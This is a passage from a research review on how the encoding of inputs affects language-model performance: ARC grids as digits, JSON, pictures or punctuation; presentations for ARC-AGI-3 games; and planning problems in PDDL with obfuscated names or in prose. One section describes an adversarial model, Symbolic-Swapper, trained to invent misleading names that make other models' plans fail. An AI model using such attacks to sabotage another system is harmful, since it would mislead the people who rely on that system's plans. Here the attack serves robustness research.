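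This is good evidence that size matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of reading a larger grid from other effects. Doubling a grid's height and width also quadruples the number of cells the model has to write, and he noticed that o3's answers sometimes followed the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size. Enlarging can also change the rule, for example from "move the block one cell" to "move it two cells", and in the row puzzles GPT-4 did much worse on the two-cell shift than on the one-cell shift.

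He also reported that older models could do up to twice as well when they attempted each task both row by row and column by column. This result agrees with the quarter-turn experiment, although a second attempt of any kind tends to raise a score. He expected a smaller benefit for models that reason at length before answering.

### Testing the reading by itself

An ARC score alone doesn't show whether the model misread the grid. Wen and colleagues therefore began by asking for no answer at all. They gave a model the first input grid of a task and asked it to describe every object, with positions in spreadsheet notation, so that P11 means column P, row 11. They used five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, mainly one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine encodings of each grid:

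- rows of run-together digits, each with its row number;
- columns of run-together digits, each with its column letter;
- rows of digits with spaces between them;
- JSON lists;
- pictures at five resolutions, with coordinates printed inside the coloured cells.

To score a description, they listed the features needed to solve the puzzle. Let T be the set of cells a feature really occupies and C the set of cells the model claimed for it. The discrepancy is

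d = (cells in T but not in C + cells in C but not in T) ÷ cells in T

Each feature has a weight w chosen by hand, and the score is 100 minus the sum of w × d. A missing dot has d = 1. A dot reported one cell away from its true place has d = 2, because one cell is missing and another is wrongly added. Large invented objects can push the score below zero.

One task has five isolated dots. The model placed all five correctly from both spaced digits and JSON. From the labelled rows, it put the green dot at Q11 instead of P11, one column too far right. From the labelled columns, it put two other dots one row too high. Wen and colleagues attribute these errors to the direction in which the grid was flattened. Miscounting is a simpler explanation that also fits. The row format gives the row number, so the model has to count only to find the column, which is the coordinate it got wrong. In the column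 format it has to count to find the row, and the errors there were in the row.

Merged digits could make that counting harder, but this experiment doesn't show that they do. Wen and colleagues display token boundaries from OpenAI's tokenizer, and Gemini's may split digits differently.

Averaged over the five tasks, JSON scored 86, the columns 78, the spaced digits 73 and the rows 71. The pictures scored between 43 and 60. Wen and colleagues attribute the pictures' errors to how a vision model cuts an image into small square patches. When cells and patches don't line up, a single cell can look like a 2×2 block.

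The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest. On one of the tasks, a large mosaic, every encoding did badly and the scores ran from 50 down to −133, so it has a large influence on the averages. When Wen and colleagues ran one further picture size twice, it scored −33 and then 45 on the mosaic, and 90 and then 50 on another task. JSON's 8-point lead is small compared with those differences. The scoring also seems to have departed from the formula. On one task, the column format misplaced two dots with a weight of 15 each, which should have lost it 60 points, but it lost only 30, the deduction for two missing dots.

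### Text and picture together

Wen and colleagues then tested combinations of encodings, using only the task with the five dots. The model first wrote instructions for solving the task and then followed them, and its score was the proportion of cells it got right. Median scores with a single text encoding ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 and averaged 0.51. The model scored 0.42 with the picture alone and 0.69 with rows, columns, JSON and the picture together.

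They credit the gain of 0.18 to cross-checking, in which the text supplies exact positions and the picture supplies shapes. But the combination of rows, columns and JSON without the picture was also among the best, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. Rows and columns together scored 0.33, worse than either by itself, although one badly mistaken set of instructions affected about half of those results. A median of 0.69 would earn nothing under ARC's all-or-nothing scoring.

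Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence on what a picture contributes, because they separated finding the rule from applying it. In their first comparison, three models found the rule from either text or pictures and always applied it to text. The second comparison used the rule found from pictures and varied the form of the grids it was applied to. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

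| Model | Rule found from text | Rule found from pictures | Rule applied to text | Rule applied to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures raised scores by 3 to 3.5 points on finding the rule but lowered them by 7 to 21 points on applying it. That makes sense if a picture conveys shapes well and individual cells badly. A 3-point gain is small enough to doubt for any one model, but all three models improved.

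### Formats for ARC-AGI-2

More recent models still did better with some text formats than with others. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and has a model choose among them. The system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best single model on the leaderboard scored about 54%.

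While building it, Land compared nine ways of writing a grid and settled on comma-separated rows. A poor choice lowered performance by about 10% relative to those rows. Lists of the coordinates of coloured cells did much worse, as did binary masks, which mark where each colour does and doesn't occur. Land gives no table of results and doesn't say whether the 10% means percentage points, so the figure is only a rough guide. It is still useful because Land was trying to get the highest score possible and so had good reason to pick the best format.

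Land attributes the worst formats' poor results more to writing the answer than to reading the grid, because models have difficulty producing such compact notations. A coordinate list also leaves the layout implicit. The model no longer has to count tokens, but it has to compare pairs of numbers to tell whether two cells belong to the same upright bar.

The system generated some of its candidate answers from pictures of the grids. Land found that slightly distorted drawings worked better than exact ones, possibly because the models tended to go through exact drawings cell by cell. On six of the 167 public test grids, the only correct candidates were ones generated from pictures. Trying more than one encoding can therefore help even when one of them is better on average.

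### How much the description adds in ARC-AGI-3

The games of ARC-AGI-3 allow even more choice in how to present a grid. Each frame has 4,096 cells and up to 16 colours. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not fix how a harness, the program that connects a model to the game, should present a frame. The harness can send an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of changes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) supplies every frame both as exact text and as an image.

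Banwait used the 28-point answer key from the previous section to compare nine presentations of the opening frames of two games. The key had seven items per frame, including the player's piece, the goal, the move counter and a winning plan. A clear and correct statement scored 2 points, a partial one 1, a missing one 0 and a misleading one −1.

| Presentation | Score out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Text only: colours, grid and list of objects | 3 |
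| Enlarged inventory of the different objects | 3 |
| Map highlighting unusual patterns | 4 |
| Lines joining shapes that match | 6 |
| Simplified redrawing of the scene | 8 |
| Predicted result of each possible action | 12 |
| Computed relations, such as which places are reachable | 15 |
| Guessed role of each object, with a test for each guess | 20 |
| Redrawing, relations and guesses together | 25 |

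The grader scored the descriptions themselves for what they stated, so the rise from 3 to 25 doesn't show that a model understood the game eight times better. A plain grid can't score well on such a key because it doesn't identify which object is the player, even if a capable model could work that out. The grader also knew which presentation was which.

A large part of the 22-point gain comes from the encoder's own guesses. Guessed roles alone scored 20, which is 17 points above the plain text. Computed relations alone scored 15, so adding the guesses to them contributed at most 10 more points. The guesses' share of the gain therefore depends on which part is added first. The relations also involve some guesswork, since the encoder needs to pick a likely player before it can compute what that player can reach.

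The guesses worked on the two frames used for development but often failed on new games. If a wrong guess counts as misleading, a guess that is right half the time, as those about the move counter were, earns an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points instead of 2. The score would therefore probably be lower than 25 on new games.

There is little direct evidence on how the presentation changes play. In one trial on the first level of one game, with a single attempt per encoding, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions on the raw grid and failed. With a picture it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and a person needs about 10. In two full runs of Banwait's system on the 25 public games, the run without the full description cleared more levels than the run with it (143 of 183, against 138) but had a lower mean score (59.4, against 63.5). The runs also differed in other settings, and Banwait does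 not claim that the description caused the difference.

When an action altered something on the far side of the screen, models in Banwait's tests that received only a list of the changed cells tended to conclude that the action had done nothing.

A stronger system depended less on the encoding. *VISTA* (2026) presents a harness that reached perfect or near-perfect scores on the public games using images. It performed comparably with flattened text grids, but needed more actions and far more tokens. At that level of performance, the encoding seems to affect efficiency more than success.

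The best models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. The official harness returns each frame as text, according to OpenAI, so a flattened grid is no longer a serious obstacle for these models. Their scores also depend on more than reading the grid, since GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

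These models also do some of the conversion themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model condensed each game into a private shorthand of objects, coordinates and rules. One of Astra's notes records the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own programs to parse the board.

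Smaller models are far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% on it, but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, so it must be able to read most static grids. Its trouble with ARC-AGI-3's games is probably mainly in exploring and planning, unless it can't read their much larger frames.

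## Planning problems in prose, in formal notation and with meaningless names

Grid puzzles contain almost no words, so many experiments add words to them and test whether the score rises. Planning problems allow the opposite experiment, because their usual notation is full of English names that an experimenter can replace with meaningless ones without changing the problem.

In a planning problem, the solver gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a *plan*, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build the required stacks.

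Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A problem has two files. The domain file defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can hold, which PDDL calls *predicates*. The task file gives the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Apart from the list of objects, two lines are enough for a small Blocksworld task:

```
(:init (on-table a) (on-table b) (clear a) (clear b) (handempty))
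(:goal (on a b))
```

Blocks a and b are on the table with nothing on top of them, the hand is empty, and the goal is to have a on b. The shortest plan has two actions, (pick-up a) and (stack a b).

### One action in three encodings

In prose, the rule for picking up a block might read: "The hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block and is no longer empty, the block is no longer on the table, and nothing can be stacked on it."

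The same rule in PDDL, with ?x standing for any block, is:

```
(:action pick-up
 :parameters (?x)
 :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
 :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
              (not (on-table ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The action is possible only if every fact under :precondition holds. The facts under :effect then become true, except that "not" marks those that stop being true. Obfuscation replaces the names with arbitrary strings:

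```
(:action wq4
 :parameters (?x)
 :precondition (and (zb1 ?x) (kf7 ?x) (ph2))
 :effect (and (mv9 ?x) (not (zb1 ?x))
              (not (kf7 ?x)) (not (ph2))))
```

PDDL's own terms, such as :precondition, stay the same. Every other name gets a single replacement, used throughout, so anyone with the key can recover the original.

A *classical planner*, a program that solves PDDL problems by searching through possible states, is unaffected. It stores a state as a set of facts. To find out whether it can pick up block a, it looks for three facts in the set, and to carry out the action it removes those three and adds one. All it does with a name is check whether it matches another name. If f is the renaming, then

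a₁, a₂, …, a_T solves the original problem exactly when f(a₁), f(a₂), …, f(a_T) solves the renamed one.

The shortest plan is also the same length after renaming. So if a language model does reliably worse on the renamed version, the change of names must be the cause.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) compared three kinds of replacement names. It gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language and asked for the legal moves, or for the position after one or more moves. The new names were numbered placeholders like "term1", unrelated nouns like "chair", or random strings of five to eight characters. Performance dropped mildly overall, most with the nouns and least with the random strings. If awkward spelling were the main problem, the random strings should have caused the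 largest drop, because they usually take more tokens than common words and a model may copy them wrongly.

### How meaningful names help

A familiar name can save a model from going back to a definition. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) gives the example that picking something up is normally followed by holding it. A model that has just written "pick-up" can predict that the hand is full because those words go together in ordinary text. If the action is called "wq4" instead, the model has to find its definition and keep track of what other meaningless names, such as "mv9" and "ph2", stand for, possibly over hundreds of steps.

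Names can also let a model recognize the whole problem. A model that sees blocks, a table and a hand may recall the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. This strategy always works, though it can take more moves than necessary.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Planning competitions had already used "mystery" domains, in which the actions' names don't match what they do. PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark that tests language models on planning, adopted this idea. It contains Blocksworld, a delivery domain called Logistics, and obfuscated versions of both, some with misleading words and some with random strings. The obfuscated Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld, and a misleading version of it might use "attack" for picking up a block. Other researchers have since applied the same kind of test to linguistics and mathematics problems.

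PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet some early models couldn't solve a single task once meaningless names replaced the original ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes the early results overall as near-complete failure. Such results supported the view that language models match familiar patterns and can't plan. A moderate drop would have been weak evidence for that view, because a person would probably also find "wq4" harder to work with than "pick-up". Failing almost every task was stronger evidence, because the prompt contained the full rules.

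Some older models with downloadable weights show the same weakness. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems but none of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. Gemma2-9B solved 40% and 27.5%, respectively. These comparisons are rough because each score is based on 40 problems and the two sets contain different problems.

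### 360 new tasks, with and without names

Corrêa and colleagues ran the largest recent test. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Miconic (operating an elevator) and Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies). They generated 45 new tasks for each domain so that no model could have memorised the answers. The tasks were much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

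Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A program called VAL checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved with the original names and then with random strings. The last two columns split the total into two groups of four domains, for a reason explained below.

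| Model | All 360 tasks | Share lost | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 0 | 100% | 5 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 41% | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | 12% | 63 → 56 | 98 → 86 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 26% | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 13% | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
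| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 6% | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks in either version. The best of three classical planners, given half an hour per task, solved 234. Without meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as a competition-winning planner, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't plan.

Stronger models tended to lose a smaller share of their solved tasks when the names were made meaningless, but there were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44 fewer tasks than GPT-5 with the original names, but the share it lost was less than half of GPT-5's. A model's training seems to matter as well as its strength.

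Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with the real ones (35), and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 41 on Spanner. Treating the two versions as separate samples gives a standard error of about 13 tasks for the difference. GPT-5's loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are far larger than that, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 is about the same size.

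Gemini 3.1 Pro's token use is better evidence that meaningful names still help it. It used substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The model seems to make up for most of the lost help by reasoning longer. It would presumably have failed more tasks under a tighter limit, so a small drop in score can hide a larger effect on token use.

### Recognising a problem in disguise

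Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the obfuscated tasks. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. For example, it identified Sokoban from rules that described pushing boxes around a grid.

A model that recognises a domain such as Sokoban despite the random names can use what it remembers about it, which could undermine the test. Memory may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on particular tasks, but it can't account for the 134 tasks the model solved in domains it never identified. If recognition explained the model's good score, it should also have lost more tasks in those domains than in the ones it recognised, but it lost seven in each group.

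GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 show a different pattern. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%. In the other domains, they lost 17% and 24%. One speculative explanation is that names help these two models mainly by pointing to a familiar problem, which Gemini 3.1 Pro can identify from the rules alone. But the four domains also include Floortile and Sokoban, where both models solved few tasks to begin with, and any extra difficulty may hurt a model more in domains where it already struggles.

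### Replacing the names a few at a time

Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate how a problem's structure and its names might each make it hard for a model. They measured structure by the length of the shortest plan, which does not depend on the names. They also found that a decades-old formula, which ignores the facts that actions remove, predicts this length well without using the names or any training. Its average rank correlation with the true length was 0.93 across three domains.

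Qwen 2.5-72B was tested on 40 Blocksworld problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names replaced. It solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the 40, respectively. The fall from 67.5% to 40% is about two and a half standard errors, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The model never declined to answer. Its extra failures came from badly formed actions and from actions that weren't possible at that point in the plan, as one would expect if the model had lost track of what the names stood for.

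This design is cleaner than comparing Blocksworld with a separately generated Mystery Blocksworld. In the same study, Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30% on Blocksworld and 35% on a separate set of Mystery Blocksworld problems, a result for which Debnath and colleagues have no explanation. With 40 problems per set, a five-point difference could easily be chance, and a difference in difficulty between the sets could hide a real effect of the names.

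### Names that mislead

Random strings remove the help that meaningful names give a model, but some other names can actively harm its planning. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to invent names that make another model's plans fail. They first trained it on random words that had already caused many failures. Then, in each round, it proposed several sets of names, and the target model tried to solve a task with each set. Symbolic-Swapper earned most of its reward when the plan failed, plus a little for names whose meanings were far from the originals. A third model gave it feedback on where the target's reasoning had gone wrong.

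The attacks cut planning success by over 70%, even on relatively easy tasks and with normally robust planning methods. They also worked on models with different architectures. The target models still showed some understanding of the renamed rules, but they reasoned worse and corrected fewer of their own mistakes. The main problem was apparently in inferring or answering rather than in reading the rules.

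Because Symbolic-Swapper searches for the worst case, its results don't indicate what a typical renaming would do. They do show that a model's score without meaningful names depends on which names replace them, although a classical planner would treat all these names alike. A model that copes well with random strings may still fail when the names suggest the wrong thing. This is consistent with Świechowski and colleagues' finding that unrelated nouns did more harm than random strings.

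### Prose against PDDL

People outside planning research rarely write their problems in PDDL, so it also matters whether models can plan equally well from prose. Alternatively, a model can translate the prose into PDDL for a classical planner, but this works only if the translation is right. Comparing PDDL with prose is less controlled than comparing names, because switching to prose keeps the meaningful names but changes the grammar, the length and usually the form of the answer.

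*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) compares prompts in PDDL, a formal planning notation, with prompts in prose. The 2026 version tests eight recent models on five sets of 100 problems, using four kinds of prompt: PDDL with one worked example, prose with one example, prose with no example, and prose in which the model keeps track of the state as it plans. The table gives the percentage of valid plans, averaged over the models.

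| Problems | PDDL, one example | Prose, one example | Prose, no example | Prose with state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three blocks | 63 | 51 | 64 | 49 |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 62 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Logistics | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevator | 60 | 57 | 2 | 39 |
| Satellite | 57 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| All | 58 | 23 | 16 | 39 |

With one example each, PDDL leads by 47 points on Satellite and by 35 points overall, but several of these figures appear to result from faults in the set-up.

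On the harder Blocksworld set, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol solved no problems from prose with one example, but solved all of them from PDDL and all of them from prose with state tracking. So it can evidently plan from prose descriptions of these problems. It also solved every three-block problem from prose with one example. On the harder set in prose with one example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro have identical results on every measure. For instance, each model's plans would need an average of 12.85 changes to match a correct plan. Models from three companies are very unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way on 100 problems. Armony and colleagues don't explain the zeros. Perhaps the prompt described a different problem from the one the checker used, and all three models gave the same correct plans for the problems they were shown. Or perhaps the parser, the program that turns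 a reply into a list of actions, extracted the same wrong plan from each reply.

The Logistics results are suspicious too. Almost no recent model solved any Logistics problems from prose, but the older o4-mini produced valid plans 91% of the time across three-block Blocksworld and Logistics. That average covers two problem sets and four kinds of prompt. If o4-mini had failed Logistics in all three prose versions, it would have failed three of the eight combinations and scored at most 62.5%, assuming similar numbers of plans in each. The nine models from 2025 together scored 42% on these two sets with PDDL, 36% with prose and one example, and 47% with prose and no example. It would be odd if newer and stronger models had lost the ability to read prose.

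On Satellite, the prose plans seem to fail because they don't reach the goal. With state tracking, 96% of them could be carried out from beginning to end, but only 17% achieved what the task required. GPT 6 Sol solved every Satellite problem from PDDL but only 11% from prose with state tracking, so it probably wasn't ignoring the goal in the prose version. The prose may have stated the goal incompletely, or the parser may have dropped some actions. If the prose left something out, the 47-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of prose itself.

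Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Armony and colleagues discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 plans they expected, about a third, because the model gave no output, ran out of time or wrote something the parser couldn't read. The percentages cover only the remaining plans, so a model isn't penalised for often failing to answer in one encoding. Some scores may rest on very few plans. Qwen3 14B's 62% on Elevator with PDDL, for example, looks like five out of eight.

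In the one-example results, the gaps are much smaller on the two sets without an obvious fault, at 12 points on three-block Blocksworld and 3 points on Elevator. This is closer to the earlier finding, cited in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), that models plan about equally well from prose and PDDL when the prompt contains a few examples. I expect PDDL to keep a small advantage in set-ups like this one, partly because a plan in PDDL can go almost directly to the checker, while a plan in prose has to get through a parser first. To test the effect of the input alone, an experimenter could require PDDL actions as the answer in both conditions and check by hand that the prose contains every fact in the original files.

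## Familiar and unfamiliar symbols for the same puzzle

Planning problems use English names, and models unsurprisingly do worse without them. The digits in an ARC grid are only labels for colours, but they can raise a model's score in two ways.

Hundreds of ARC tasks have been public for years as grids of digits. A model may have been trained on many of these grids and learned skills that work only with digits.

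Digits also have an order and a size, which colours don't. Suppose that in every demonstration the object to remove happens to be made of 7s, and the others of lower digits. A model can then succeed with the rule "remove the largest number". A person looking at the colours wouldn't think of that rule, which fails when the colours change.

### ConceptARC as text and as pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (October 2025, later revised), Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and colleagues looked for such rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style tasks, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

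The experiment covered three reasoning models, with one attempt per task. The models received the grids as digits or as pictures, and in some runs could write and run Python code. In every condition, they had to return a rule in words and an output grid in digits. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
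|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

o3 did slightly better than people if it read digits, and far worse if it saw the pictures that people saw. No one has tested people on the digits, so the comparison of 77.1% with 73.0% is between two different encodings.

The picture condition also made answering harder, because a model had to turn the colours back into digits. Models commonly got the grid's dimensions wrong, placed objects slightly out of position, or gave a colour the wrong number. Python helped o3 because the model could use image-processing libraries to measure the grid.

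Some of the differences in the text column also come from how the models formatted their answers. Claude often wrote correct grids in a layout the prompt hadn't asked for, such as one with extra brackets or slashes between rows. Accepting these grids would raise its text score from 60.2% to 72.5%, while o3's would stay at 77.1%.

### Performance and competence

*Performance* is a test-taker's observed results, such as its score on a benchmark. *Competence* is the general ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A model can have one without the other. It may get the right grid from a rule that works by luck, or find the right rule and then miscopy the grid.

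To assess competence more directly, Beger and colleagues graded the rules that models and people gave. A rule was *intended* if it captured the idea behind the task, *unintended* if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and *wrong* if it didn't fit them.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a typical person gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration, so the graders called it unintended rather than wrong, although it produced a wrong grid on the test input. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which was wrong because it didn't fit the demonstrations.

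Among o3's correct grids in the text condition with Python, 73% came with an intended rule, 21% with an unintended one and 6% with a wrong one. For people, 3% of the rules were unintended and 4% wrong, but the graders couldn't classify another 19%. Excluding the unclassified rules, 9% of people's rules were unintended or wrong, compared with 27% of o3's. If all the unclassified rules had been unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's, but that is unlikely.

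Only some of the unintended rules depend on digits. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule is a poor substitute for "the shape at the bottom", but it would work equally well with any symbols. So the share of o3's correct grids that came from a valid rule about digit values must be below 21%.

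Counting intended rules instead of correct grids also changes the comparison between text and pictures. The text figures for intended rules in this table are calculated from the published breakdown. The models could use Python in all the runs.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
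| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

The score overstates the competence of o3 and Gemini on text and understates it on pictures. The gap between the two encodings shrinks from 46 points to 17 for o3 and from 55 to about 23 for Gemini. It shrinks only from 48 to 43 for Claude, so pictures seem to have stopped Claude from finding the rule at all.

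The grading is imperfect, since four graders working separately agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules. The stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rule wasn't just an afterthought. When each model repeated 48 of the tasks three times, its three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases, so an unintended rule is often one of several that a model might give rather than a fixed strategy.

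Newer models also produce correct grids more often than they pass a stricter test of understanding. *PotARCin* (2026) added five related checks (definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion) to each ARC-AGI-1 training task. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time but passed all five checks on only 38% to 58% of tasks. Some of that gap comes from requiring a model to pass every check, since a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 33% of the time.

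ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. For this reason, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each in *ConceptARC at Scale*. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of tasks. A wrong rule that happens to give the right answer on some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional copying errors.

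### Ten punctuation marks for ten digits

Beger and colleagues also directly tested whether the digits matter. They replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a punctuation mark, so that 0 became !, 1 became ?, and so on up to 9, which became /. They kept the prompt the same. GPT-5.2 attempted every task twice in each encoding, at medium effort.

| Tasks | Pass | Digits | Punctuation marks | Drop |
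|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, which has 400 tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so a drop of 14 points is too large to be due to chance. On the smaller ARC-AGI-2 set, the standard error is about 4 to 5 points, so the first drop could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

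Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 has *overfitted* to the digits, meaning that training on ARC tasks taught it patterns that don't carry over to other symbols. They add that it may also use numerical shortcuts, like those in the rules above, that are unavailable when marks replace the digits. Their test, which they call preliminary, can't separate the effects of training from those of shortcuts.

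Two other explanations don't involve ARC training. One is tokenization. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC solver whose designers cut its vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, partly to keep digits from merging. Punctuation marks can merge too, perhaps with the commas or brackets around them, and some marks may merge more than others.

The marks also have other uses. In many programming languages, ! means "not" and # can start a comment. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied one punctuation mark in the prompts for a science quiz (also called ARC, but unrelated to the grid puzzles). One model scored 82% with ! and 66% with ?, the marks that replaced 0 and 1 in the grids. Another model scored between 46% and 53% with every mark.

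However, replacing digits with symbols doesn't always lower scores much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this on digit matrices, puzzles in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three table. GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 79.2%, and people's from 71.5% to 70.4%. The puzzles had been invented recently, so GPT-4 can't have had much practice with them. GPT-5.2's drop came on a well-known benchmark, which favours practice as the explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because GPT-4 is a much older model and the symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down.

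Three more tests would help explain the results. Shuffling the ten digits would keep the familiar format but change which colours have the larger numbers, so a drop in score would suggest that the model uses shortcuts based on those numbers. Replacing the digits with ten letters would avoid the special meanings of punctuation. Comparing digits with punctuation marks on newly written tasks would show whether GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the public answers in digit form.

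### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

An older dispute concerns symbols whose order is part of the puzzle. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such puzzles without any training on them. They took this as evidence that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

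Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar alphabet. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) put the letters in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t, and gave this new alphabet at the start of the prompt. Some puzzles also used steps of two letters instead of one. For example, q a h v becomes q a h m because m comes two places after v in the new alphabet, so k w b f should become k w b t. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on such puzzles.

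Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced it with an ordered list of other symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

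The best argument comes from a check on whether the models understood the new alphabet. They could usually name the letter just before or after a given one, so they had the information they needed but failed to use it in the analogy. On harder puzzles, the contrast between models and people faded because people also did badly.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) responds to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, arguing that a scrambled alphabet tests counting because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 run code, which it used to look up positions without being told to. It then did about as well as people. If GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy, a tool for finding positions should not have been enough for it to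 do that well.

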